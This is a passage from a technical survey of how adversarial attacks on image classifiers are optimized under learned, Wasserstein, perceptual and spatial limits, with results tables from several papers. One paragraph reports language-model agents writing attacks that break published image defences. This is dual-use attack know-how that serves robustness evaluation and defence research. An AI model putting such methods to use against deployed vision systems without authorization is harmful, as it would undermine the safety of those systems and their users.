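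Nearly all of the improvement came from learning the size of the squares. On one model with 1,000 queries, the two hand-designed schedules left the model with 76.7% and 76.8% accuracy. Learning the size reduced this to 73.7%, and learning the colour as well, to 73.4%. The learned schedule keeps squares large for longer when they often succeed. On one of the models, the colour network chose black and white squares more often.

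The same two networks worked on other datasets without retraining. On two CIFAR-100 models, they lowered accuracy by 3.5 and 4.9 points more than the better hand-designed schedule at 500 queries, but by only 0.1 and 0.4 points more at 5,000. The gains on two robust ImageNet models were about one to three points, with standard errors of about one point. Targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks improved much more. On a ResNet-50, the original Square Attack had failed on 62.5% of images after 2,500 queries, while the learned version had failed on 27.8%. However, the learned version did slightly worse in untargeted attacks on an Inception v3 network with 2,500 or more queries.

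### Searching over known attacks

A search program can also look for the best way to combine existing update rules. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, run attacks in sequence, starting each from the image the previous one produced. If the total change exceeds the limit, the method projects the image back within it between attacks.

For L-infinity limits, their program chose from six attacks and a "do nothing" option, with eight perturbation sizes and eight numbers of steps. That gives 448 choices at each position and about 90 million chains of length three. A genetic algorithm searched for chains that lowered accuracy with few gradient computations. The best chain ran 50 steps of a multi-targeted attack, which tries each wrong class, then 25 more steps of the same attack, then 125 steps of the Carlini and Wagner attack.

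On seven CIFAR-10 defences, this chain lowered accuracy 0.07 to 0.68 points further than AutoAttack did, while using 800 gradients instead of 4,850. On two ImageNet models with L-infinity limits, the difference was about two points. The search took three GPU-days, but one chain found on a single CIFAR-10 model worked across these tests.

Part of the improvement comes from running attacks in sequence. An ensemble that started every attack from the original image, also with 800 gradients, did 0.2 to 0.9 points worse than the chain on the CIFAR-10 defences, but the two used slightly different attacks, so the gap may not be due to order alone. The choice of objective also mattered. Mao and colleagues found that combining PGD with its momentum version added little, since both maximise the same loss in similar ways, while adding a margin-loss attack to cross-entropy attacks helped. All the attacks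 that needed a step size used an automatic one, and the search produced no new update rules.

#### Changing the defended network as well

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, searched a larger space. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, is a different method from the 2022 attack with nearly the same name. It works in two stages:

1. Try removing layers from the network, or replacing the gradients of non-differentiable layers with smooth approximations. Keep the changes that make a standard APGD attack strongest on the original network.
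2. Choose an attack, its settings and its loss. Test 64 candidates on 100 images, keep the best quarter, and test those on more images until one remains. Repeat this on the images that have survived so far, until there are three attacks.

The altered network only helps to produce candidate images. An image counts as an error only if it also fools the original network.

Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defences. On five leading adversarially trained models, accuracy under the two differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the attacks the tool found ran 1.5 to 3.6 times faster. On ten other defences, the tool lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack. The largest difference was for a defence that rejects suspicious images. Its accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under a sequence of three discovered attacks, and 26.87% under a sequence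 of eight.

In their ablation experiments, letting the program tune four older attacks, including PGD, gave a result on average 5.5% stronger than the best of the four with default settings. Removing the choice of loss weakened the search by 3% on average. On one defence, removing a layer that distorted the gradients accounted for most of a ten-point drop in accuracy. These experiments used different baselines, so the percentages can't be added. None of them tested a new update rule, and all the attacks found for the five leading models were versions of APGD.

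### Defences unlike the training models

A recurrent optimizer still depends on the classifier's gradients. For the classifier with oversized logits, the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero. Xiong and Hsieh's optimizer starts with its memory at zero and has no biases, so every step would be zero and the attack would fail just as PGD does. With biases, the image would change, but the optimizer would receive the same input for every pixel and apply the same step to each, making the whole image lighter or darker regardless of its content.

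Larger gradients can also change how a learned rule behaves. In the one-unit example, gradients of 1 and then −0.2 produced two upward steps. If another classifier's gradients were 100 times larger, the memory would go to almost exactly 1 and then −1, so the learned momentum would disappear and the second step would reverse at full size. PGD's sign step doesn't change when the gradients are rescaled.

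MAMA's tests can't rule out such failures, because all of its training and test defences rely on adversarial training and have fairly useful gradients. The networks trained for Square Attack should be less sensitive to the defence, since their only inputs are the time elapsed and the recent success rate. But like the original Square Attack, they can still fail on randomized defences.

Adaptive AutoAttack avoids part of the problem by starting a new search for each defence, but it can only combine the parts its designers supplied. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by removing the NES attack from the list and running the search against a defence whose accuracy NES was known to reduce to 0.16%. The search found another attack that reduced the accuracy to 2.31%, which would have been enough to discredit the defence.

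In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences and found that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Language models have since weakened that conclusion. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of image defences and asked them to write attacks. In the paper's later conference version, an ensemble of agents broke 37% of real-world defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

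The earlier version reports that the best agent on real-world defences, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed to get 20 of 51 implementations running in a usable form, failed to make another nine differentiable, and found no useful gradient direction for nine more. A better update rule could have helped directly with only two failures, where the agent had a working one-step attack but couldn't turn it into PGD.

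## How are attacks optimized when the limit is a Wasserstein distance?

A Wasserstein limit depends on how far brightness moves across the image, unlike an Lp limit. The first attack for this limit only approximated the projection onto the set of allowed images, and it missed most of the adversarial examples in that set. One CIFAR-10 network kept 65.6% accuracy under a tuned version of the approximate attack, but only 3.4% under an attack with exact projection.

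### The cost of moving brightness

Let x be the original image and z an altered one with the same total brightness, or mass. A transport plan Π lists how much mass Πᵢⱼ goes from each pixel i to each pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns x into z:

W(x, z) = minimum over Π of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where no entry of Π is negative, each row i sums to xᵢ and each column j sums to zⱼ. Mass that stays where it is costs nothing. In a colour image, mass moves only within its own colour channel.

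Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed limiting attacks by Wasserstein distance in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. The mass moved times the distance it moves, summed over the image, can be at most ε times the image's total mass, so ε = 0.1 allows a tenth of the mass to move by one pixel, or a twentieth to move by two.

A small change in Wasserstein distance can be large in an Lp norm, and vice versa. Shifting a thin white line on a black background by one pixel changes some pixels from 1 to 0, which is the largest possible L-infinity change, but the Wasserstein distance is only 1 per unit of mass because everything moves one pixel. The opposite happens in a uniform grey image that is 224 pixels wide, with every pixel at 0.5. Darkening the left half by 0.03 and brightening the right half by 0.03 stays within the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, but it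 moves 3% of the mass an average of 112 pixels, so the Wasserstein distance is 3.36 per unit of mass.

(Some papers, such as Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, use a Wasserstein limit on the whole data distribution instead of on the pixels of one image. That is a different threat model.)

### Projected Sinkhorn iterations

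After each step, PGD has to project the result onto the nearest image within the Wasserstein limit. Clipping can't do this, because whether an image is within the limit depends on the optimal transport plan between it and the original. The projection therefore has to search for the image and the plan together. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so its plan has more than a million entries, one for each pair of source and destination pixels.

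Wong and colleagues made two simplifications. They let mass move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, which leaves 25 destinations per pixel. The resulting images still obey the full limit, but the attack can't move anything by more than two pixels in either direction. They also added an entropy term to the projection:

minimize ½‖w − z‖² + τ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

The new term favours plans that spread each pixel's mass evenly over its neighbours. With it, the best plan has a simple form, Πᵢⱼ = aᵢ · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ) · bⱼ, with one factor for each source, one for each destination, and a price ψ on distance. The projected Sinkhorn algorithm adjusts these in turn:

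1. Rescale each aᵢ so that pixel i sends out exactly the mass it has.
2. Solve for each bⱼ so that the mass arriving at pixel j matches the projected image.
3. Move ψ towards the price at which the plan's cost meets the limit.
4. Repeat until the values settle, which typically takes 30 to 40 rounds on CIFAR-10.

Projected Sinkhorn returns an image inside the Wasserstein ball, but not the nearest one. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) measured the error on two random 400-pixel images 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give a distance of exactly 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn gave between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the entropy weight τ. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm moved it to a distance of 0.555 or less. Lowering τ reduced the error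 but took more iterations and eventually caused numerical failures.

PGD with small steps makes almost no progress if every projection pulls the image back towards the original. On MNIST with a limit of 0.5, the attack's images ended at an average distance of only 0.11.

### Searching over transport plans

Wu and colleagues avoid projecting images by optimizing the transport plan Π. The column sums of Π give the altered image, so the attack can maximize the loss over all plans whose row sums equal x and whose transport cost is at most B, which is ε times the total mass. One backward pass gives all the derivatives required, because the derivative of the loss with respect to Πᵢⱼ equals its derivative with respect to the destination pixel j, wherever the mass came from.

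For example, suppose three pixels lie in a line, one unit apart, with one unit of mass on the first and a budget of 0.5. The loss rises by 3 for each unit of mass moved to the second pixel and by 4 for each unit moved to the third. The best plan moves half of the mass to the second pixel, for a gain of 1.5. The third pixel offers a larger gain per unit of mass, but it is twice as far away, so the budget allows only a quarter of the mass to move there, for a gain of 1.

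#### Exact projection

A PGD step of size 0.2 changes the plan's first row from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0.6, 0.8), which contains too much mass. To find the nearest allowed plan, the method sets a penalty λ on distance and subtracts λCᵢⱼ from each entry. It then projects each row separately onto the non-negative rows with the right total by subtracting a constant from all the row's entries and setting any negative ones to zero.

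With λ = 0, the result is (0.533, 0.133, 0.333). Its total transport is 0.133 + 2 × 0.333 = 0.8, which exceeds the limit of 0.5, so λ must increase. At λ = 0.15, the row becomes (0.683, 0.133, 0.183), and the total transport is exactly 0.5. Raising λ never increases the total transport, so the method can find λ by bisection, halving the range of possible values at each step. This dual projection replaces a search over thousands or millions of entries with a search for one number.

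The step gains about 1.13 here, less than the best possible 1.5. Later PGD steps would close the gap.

#### Frank-Wolfe over plans

At each step of a Frank-Wolfe attack, the linear minimization oracle (LMO) receives the slopes with their signs reversed, h = (0, −3, −4). It has to minimize Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼhⱼ within the same budget. Wu and colleagues again put a price on distance:

1. For any price λ ≥ 0, add λ(Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ − B) to the objective. This term is zero or negative for every plan within the budget, so minimizing the new objective gives a lower bound on the true minimum.
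2. Drop the budget as a separate constraint. The rows no longer affect one another, and pixel i should send all its mass to the pixel j with the smallest hⱼ + λCᵢⱼ.
3. The lower bound is therefore

   D(λ) = −λB + Σᵢ xᵢ · minⱼ (hⱼ + λCᵢⱼ)

4. Choose λ to make this bound as high as possible. For a linear problem, the highest bound equals the true minimum.

D has a single peak or a flat top, and its slope at λ is the cost of the plan from step 2 minus the budget. If that plan overspends, the price is too low. If it underspends, the price is too high. In the three-pixel example, the second pixel's score is −3 + λ and the third's is −4 + 2λ:

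| Price λ | Scores of the three pixels | Where the mass goes | Transport cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, −2.5, −3 | Third pixel | 2 | −3.25 |
| 2 | 0, −1, 0 | Second pixel | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2 | First or second pixel | 0 to 1 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 4 | First pixel | 0 | −2 |

D peaks at −1.5 when λ = 3, which matches the gain of 1.5 found directly. But λ alone doesn't determine the plan, because any split of the mass between the first two pixels has the same score. Only an even split meets the limit exactly. A tiny rounding error could send all the mass to the second pixel, which would reach twice the limit.

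Wu and colleagues add their own entropy term to break such ties. Each pixel's mass then splits in proportion to exp(−(hⱼ + λCᵢⱼ)/τ). With τ = 1, the λ that meets the budget is about 3.27 and the plan is (0.54, 0.41, 0.04), with a value of −1.41 instead of −1.5. As τ shrinks, the plan approaches the even split. Their attack uses τ = 0.001 after scaling the largest slope to 1, so the error is very small. Unlike projected Sinkhorn, this method does not slow down when τ is small.

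#### Keeping pixels in range

Moving mass can push a pixel above 1. Clipping the pixel would destroy mass, which leaves the Wasserstein distance undefined. Wu and colleagues therefore end the attack with a single run of a slower projection that also limits how much mass each pixel may receive. This projection can weaken the attack considerably. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy under PGD with dual projection was 42.6% before the final projection and 63.4% after.

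### How much robustness was only apparent

Wu and colleagues ran all three methods on the same undefended networks. The table gives the robust accuracies, including results for projected Sinkhorn at two entropy weights. Accuracy without an attack was 98.9% on MNIST, 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on 100 ImageNet images.

| Dataset | ε | Projected Sinkhorn, larger τ | Projected Sinkhorn, smaller τ | PGD with dual projection | Frank-Wolfe |
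|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.5% | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 78.0% | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 68.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.005 | 52.4% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.005, projected Sinkhorn missed errors on at least 62% of images even after tuning, and on at least 82% with its original entropy weight. The comparison favoured projected Sinkhorn, because its images did not have to pass the final correction for pixel range. Wong and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of the same kind of network to 3%, but at ε = 0.1, a limit 20 times as large.

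The choice between PGD and Frank-Wolfe mattered far less. PGD with dual projection was slightly stronger in most tests, by at most about four points. That difference may come from tuning rather than the method, because PGD used tuned step sizes while Frank-Wolfe used a standard schedule.

The exact methods were also faster. On CIFAR-10, dual projection usually needed 15 rounds, compared with 79 for the better version of projected Sinkhorn, and each round took a fifth to a seventh as long, which makes one projection roughly 26 to 37 times faster. The Frank-Wolfe LMO was another two to three times faster per round. On ImageNet, the advantage per round was only about twofold. On a different graphics card, projected Sinkhorn's rounds were slightly faster than dual projection's, but it still needed far more of them.

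#### Networks trained against the weak attack

Wong and colleagues used projected Sinkhorn for adversarial training and reported 76% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1. But Wu and colleagues later attacked a network from the same project and reduced its accuracy to 41.2% at ε = 0.005, a limit 20 times smaller.

On MNIST, training against the weak attack, projected Sinkhorn, seems to have made the network more vulnerable. At ε = 0.1, the trained network kept 95.0% accuracy under projected Sinkhorn but only 1.1% under PGD with dual projection. The undefended network kept 63.4% under the same PGD attack. Training with the Frank-Wolfe attack worked much better. At ε = 0.5, one network trained this way kept 59.7% accuracy under the strongest of the three attacks, while the network trained with projected Sinkhorn kept 0.6%.

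Results on that older MNIST network also showed a weakness in the Frank-Wolfe attack. The network's accuracy under attack rose from 4.8% at ε = 0.1 to 39.6% at ε = 0.5, even though the larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one. Without the correction for pixel range, accuracy fell from 0.8% to 0.0%. The attack was finding strong plans that put too much mass on single pixels, and the correction then weakened them. An attack that kept pixel values in range throughout would avoid this.

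Wong and colleagues observed that Wasserstein perturbations follow the shapes in an image. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the entropy term, which spreads mass evenly. This has little effect in flat regions, where incoming and outgoing mass cancel, but it blurs edges. With exact projection, the attack moves only a few pixels, and the perturbations no longer follow the shapes.

### Corrections to the threat model

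*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) identifies two mistakes in the original set-up. The first is that the definition rescaled both images to a total mass of 1 before comparing them, so the distance between an image and a uniformly dimmed copy was zero. Dividing every pixel by 30 made an adversarially trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test set. Hu and colleagues instead require both images to have the same total mass.

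The second mistake was clipping pixels to the valid range after the projection, which can take an image outside the ball. This rarely mattered for the original attack, which often moved images less than half of the allowed distance. With stronger attacks, clipped images exceeded the limit by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. Hu and colleagues instead built the valid pixel range into the Sinkhorn iterations. That raised the running time on the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes, but starting each projection from the previous one's solution reduced it to 38.

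They also changed the PGD step while keeping the entropy term. The original attack took small steps along the sign of the gradient. The new one takes much larger steps along the gradient itself. These are accuracies for the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained adversarially:

| Attack | ε ≈ 0.13 | ε ≈ 0.26 | ε ≈ 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steps | 94% | 91% | 83% |
| Larger sign steps | 88% | 69% | 12% |
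| Larger gradient steps | 39% | 8% | 1% |

The original attack was therefore weak because of its poor steps as well as its inexact projection. The two problems made each other worse, since a projection that pulls every image inwards does the most damage when steps are small. Exact projection still seems to bring a further benefit. It reduced the accuracy of a network from the same project to 1.1% at ε = 0.1, compared with 39% here at a slightly larger limit, though the two papers may not have attacked the same copy of the network.

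Wong and colleagues justified the Wasserstein limit partly by its natural fit with shifts and rotations, but Hu and colleagues found that training against their stronger attack rarely helped with either. On MNIST, shifting images by 10% of their width left the trained network with 82.3% accuracy and an ordinary one with 85.8%. Part of the reason is scale, since shifting a CIFAR-10 image by 5% of its width produces a Wasserstein distance of about 1, which is 200 times the largest limit that Wu and colleagues used on that dataset. The clearest benefit was against blurring on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under a mild blur rose from 35.1% to 69.5%.

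### Flows between neighbouring pixels

Later work replaces the transport plan with the net flow across each border between two pixels. This is enough when distance counts horizontal and vertical steps, because any move is then a chain of moves between neighbours. For example, moving 0.5 units from the first pixel of a line to the third gives flows of 0.5 and 0.5, whose absolute sum is 1, the same as the transport cost. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, proved that the smallest such sum that turns one image into another always equals the Wasserstein distance between them, so the Wasserstein limit becomes an L1 limit on the flows. An MNIST image needs 1,512 flows, compared with more than 600,000 entries in a full plan.

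Wegel, Assion and colleagues ran PGD on these flows in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021). In initial experiments with at most 30 iterations per attack, their method was about 160 times faster than the original projected Sinkhorn attack, but its perturbations were about 1.2 times as large. They did not compare it with dual projection, which *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) used as its Wasserstein test.

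#### Certified bounds

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no adversarial example exists within some radius. Many certification methods track the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take. Wong and colleagues explain that this fails under a Wasserstein limit because even a small budget can move all of any single pixel's mass to its neighbours, which makes each pixel's range too wide for the bounds to be useful.

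Levine and Feizi used randomized smoothing instead. Their classifier adds random noise to the flows many times and takes a vote. If the winning class has a share p of the votes and the noise has scale σ, no perturbation within this radius can change the answer:

radius = (σ/4) · log(p / (1 − p))

The method estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, the radius is 0.0132, which is also the best median radius on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the best median radius was 0.00022, which covers moving about 0.02% of the mass by one pixel.

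Levine and Feizi attacked the smoothed MNIST classifier with projected Sinkhorn, which needed a median radius about 100 times larger than the certified one to fool it. A stronger attack would probably narrow this gap, and better certificates can narrow it too. Wegel and colleagues passed the flow version of a three-layer MNIST network to an existing verifier and certified radii about four times as large as those from smoothing. However, the two results are for different networks, and the verifier scales badly with depth, while smoothing works for a classifier of any size.

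## How are attacks optimized under perceptual, spatial and other limits?

Researchers have also limited attacks by a neural network's measure of how different two images are, by how far an image may be rotated or shifted, and by the settings of simulated fog or snow. PGD works well under some of these limits, but under others, penalty methods, general constrained solvers or grid search find many more errors. For small rotations and shifts, one CIFAR-10 network had 62.7% accuracy under a gradient attack and 2.8% under a grid search.

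### A distance measured inside a network

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by the activations they produce inside a trained classifier. The calculation rescales the activations at each position of each layer to length 1, adjusts for the size of the layer, and joins everything into one long vector φ(x). The distance is then

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS distance as an attack limit. They showed people original images, each paired with a version altered by one of seven kinds of attack. How often people noticed a difference correlated at 0.94 with the LPIPS distance measured using AlexNet, an older network.

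The allowed set contains every image within distance ε of the original. Because φ is a neural network, this set need not be convex, and no formula gives the nearest allowed image. The steepest step is also hard to find, because the same change to a pixel can be conspicuous in one place and barely noticeable in another. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks for this set, both using the margin loss.

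#### Perceptual PGD

The first attack keeps PGD's two stages and approximates each:

1. Replace φ with a linear estimate. If J is the Jacobian of φ at the current image, a small change v moves the image a distance of about ‖Jv‖.
2. Find the change that raises the loss most for a distance of η. It is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss.
3. Compute this change with five rounds of the conjugate-gradient method, which needs only products of JᵀJ with a vector.
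4. If the image is now outside the limit, move it back along the gradient of the distance until it is inside. This usually takes two or three rounds.

For example, let g be (1, 1), and let a change to the first pixel count four times as much towards the distance as the same change to the second. With η = 0.1, the best step is (0.006, 0.097), for a predicted gain of 0.103. The largest allowed step along the gradient is (0.024, 0.024), for a predicted gain of 0.049.

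#### The Lagrangian perceptual attack

The second attack lets the image leave the allowed set but charges a penalty for doing so:

maximize margin(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

Suppose that the margin is −1 + 3d along some path and that ε is 0.5. With λ = 1, the objective still rises at a rate of 2 outside the limit, so the attack keeps moving past it. With λ = 10, the objective falls at a rate of 7 outside the limit, so its maximum is at d = 0.5, where the margin is 0.5 and the attack succeeds. Any λ above 3 gives the same maximum, so a finite penalty is enough.

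The right λ isn't known in advance, so the attack starts with λ = 0.01 and runs for 40 steps. If the resulting image is outside the limit, the attack multiplies λ by ten. It runs five such rounds, each starting from the previous round's image, and projects only once, at the end.

#### Which attack was stronger

The table gives accuracies at a limit of 0.5, measured with AlexNet. ImageNet-100 contains every tenth ImageNet class. Perceptual training is adversarial training with a faster version of the Lagrangian attack, and manifold regularization is a defence that doesn't train on attacks.

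| Dataset | Defence | Perceptual PGD | Lagrangian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | L2 adversarial training | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Perceptual training, AlexNet distance | 31.1% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 adversarial training | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Perceptual training, AlexNet distance | 26.6% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Manifold regularization | 8.7% | 9.1% |

The Lagrangian attack outperformed the other by up to 30 points and did worse only on the last network, by 0.4 points. The published formulas imply about 1,000 forward and backward passes per image for either attack, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead.

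Part of the difference comes from the projection. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a cruder projection, which moves the image straight back towards the original. On one ImageNet-100 network, this raised accuracy under perceptual PGD from 28.7% to 45.2%, but under the Lagrangian attack only from 2.4% to 4.2%. A poor projection weakens an attack more when the attack may need it at every step, as also happened under Wasserstein limits. The ranking was less clear when the attacked network's own activations defined the distance. The Lagrangian attack was then 3.7 points stronger than perceptual PGD with the cruder projection, but 4.1 points weaker with the other.

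The Lagrangian attack also made more visible changes at the same limit. People noticed the changes in 27% of its images, compared with 9% for perceptual PGD. With twice the limit, perceptual PGD had similar visibility, at 25%, but succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the Lagrangian attack.

The faster version used for training skips the final projection, so its images can end up outside the limit, which seems to help training. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection on CIFAR-10, the share of images that withstood four other kinds of attack fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Training without projection at a smaller limit of 0.4 gave a similar 4.9%, which suggests that the overshooting simply made the effective limit larger.

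### General constrained solvers

Foolbox includes an attack that uses SLSQP, a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. SLSQP repeatedly fits a quadratic model to the objective and a linear model to each constraint, then solves that simpler problem to find the next step. Rauber and colleagues use it to look for the smallest L2 perturbation but report no results for this attack. Standard versions of SLSQP store a matrix as large as the Hessian, which is impractical for large images.

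Solvers of this kind usually assume smooth functions, while ReLU networks and the L-infinity norm have kinks. PyGRANSO, a solver described in *NCVX* (2022), needs functions that are differentiable only almost everywhere. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, turned it into an attack. PyGRANSO minimizes a penalty function, μ · (−loss) + total violation, in which a smaller μ has the same effect as a larger λ above:

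1. Estimate the curvature of the penalty function from past gradients, as L-BFGS does.
2. Solve a quadratic problem for a direction. If that direction would not reduce the violation enough, lower μ and try again.
3. Search along the direction for a good step length.
4. Stop when the violation and an estimate of the distance from a stationary point are both below a tolerance, typically 0.01.

The last step checks whether a run has converged or just run out of iterations, a check that PGD lacks. This check can't rule out a higher maximum elsewhere.

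PyGRANSO was slow when used directly, because the valid range alone adds a constraint for every pixel value. Liang and colleagues fold these constraints into one by taking the length of the vector of violations. If three pixels have values of 1.03, 0.5 and −0.04, they violate the range by 0.03, 0 and 0.04, so the folded violation is 0.05. The attack also caps the margin loss at 0.01, since any positive margin is already an error and a higher one would only draw the solver away from satisfying the constraints. It tries ten random starts briefly, then runs the most promising one in full.

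#### Against APGD on ordinary norms

On adversarially trained networks, the folded solver roughly matched APGD when both used the margin loss. The last two columns combine attacks, counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

| Dataset and limit | APGD, margin | PyGRANSO, margin | APGD, two losses | APGD and PyGRANSO, two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 81.06% | 81.02% | 80.92% | 80.77% |
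| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 67.71% | 68.20% | 67.33% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, L2 | 44.06% | 43.52% | 40.86% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, L-infinity | 47.54% | 47.72% | 45.20% | 45.12% |

Adding PyGRANSO lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.40 percentage points, but PyGRANSO took about ten times as long as APGD. Running APGD from more random starts might have found as many extra errors in that time. With the cross-entropy loss and an L-infinity limit, PyGRANSO nearly failed on CIFAR-10, leaving accuracy at 88.71%, compared with 69.44% for APGD. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the loss's gradient, which grows as the loss rises and upsets the balance between the loss and the constraints.

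The solver also needs more tuning than its designers first suggested. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) presented it as free of delicate tuning, but that version left 72.8% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity test with the margin loss. The designers' later changes lowered that accuracy by 4.6 points, many times the further drop from adding the solver to APGD.

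It looked better as a minimum-norm attack. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, it found L1 perturbations averaging 12.0 in size, compared with 13.9 for FAB, and it was usually faster. For L2 and L-infinity, the two attacks were nearly equal.

#### How often each attack broke the limit

The solver's main advantage is that it accepts unusual distances. Liang and colleagues ran it on the 5,000 ImageNet-100 validation images with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, attacking a network with perceptual training. Success here requires an image that is both misclassified and inside the limit:

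| Attack | Outside the limit, cross-entropy | Success, cross-entropy | Outside the limit, margin | Success, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Lagrangian attack | 73.8% | 3.5% | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| Lagrangian attack | 0% | 80.5% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Perceptual PGD | 5.4% | 25.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| PyGRANSO | 0.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 100% |

With the margin loss, PyGRANSO found adversarial examples for the 3% of images that the Lagrangian attack had missed. Changing the Lagrangian attack's loss made a much larger difference, of 16.5 points. The limit of 0.5 is also loose. PyGRANSO found an adversarial example at a much smaller distance on each of 85 images, so a limit closer to those distances would separate the attacks better.

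The figures for perceptual PGD are suspiciously low. The network misclassifies 25% of these images without any attack, so a success rate of 25.5% means the attack did almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues reported 31.1% accuracy under perceptual PGD for the same kind of network, or about 69% success, but their result for the Lagrangian attack was within two points of the one here. Liang and colleagues probably ran perceptual PGD with weaker settings.

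They also tested L1.5 and L8 limits, for which projection has no simple formula. For each of 60 images, they found the smallest adversarial perturbation they could, then attacked again with a limit 20% larger. Every image therefore had a known adversarial example within the new limit. The second attack still found none for 13% of images under L1.5 and 1% under L8, so even a solver that reports its own progress can stop at a poor maximum.

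### Rotations and translations

An attacker who may only rotate and shift an image chooses three numbers, an angle and two distances. The loss is differentiable with respect to all three, and PGD's projection step only has to clip each number to its range. But Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found gradient attacks unreliable for these transformations.

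The attacks could rotate an image by up to 30° either way and shift it by about 10% of its width, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. The gradient attack took 200 steps from a random start. The grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in total. A third attack tried ten random combinations and kept the one on which the model did worst.

| Network | No attack | Gradient attack | Ten random tries | Grid search |
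|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial training | 98.7% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 85.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random tries beat 200 gradient steps on every network because the loss has many low peaks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and large flat areas on MNIST. The rotation angles that fool a network often form several separate ranges. For example, if a network fails only between −19° and −15° and its loss has a minor peak at 6°, a gradient attack that starts at 0° may climb to 6° and stop there. The grid's angles are 2° apart, so at least two fall in the range where the network fails.

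The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gradient attack, which had only one starting point. With about as many passes through the network as the grid search needs, it could have made 19 runs of 20 steps, and the starting points alone would have been as good as 19 random tries. The extra runs would probably have narrowed the gap, but largely by covering the space rather than by following gradients.

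A grid could also miss errors between its points, but this seems to matter little. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds the most errors and reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly more.

Grid search takes too long to run on every training image, so Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts. Compared with training on a single random transformation, this raised accuracy under grid search from 58.9% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 52.8% on ImageNet. They also tested a combined attack that used grid search to choose the rotation and shift and PGD to choose a small L-infinity change to the pixels. It reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the two separate reductions.

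### Moving every pixel separately

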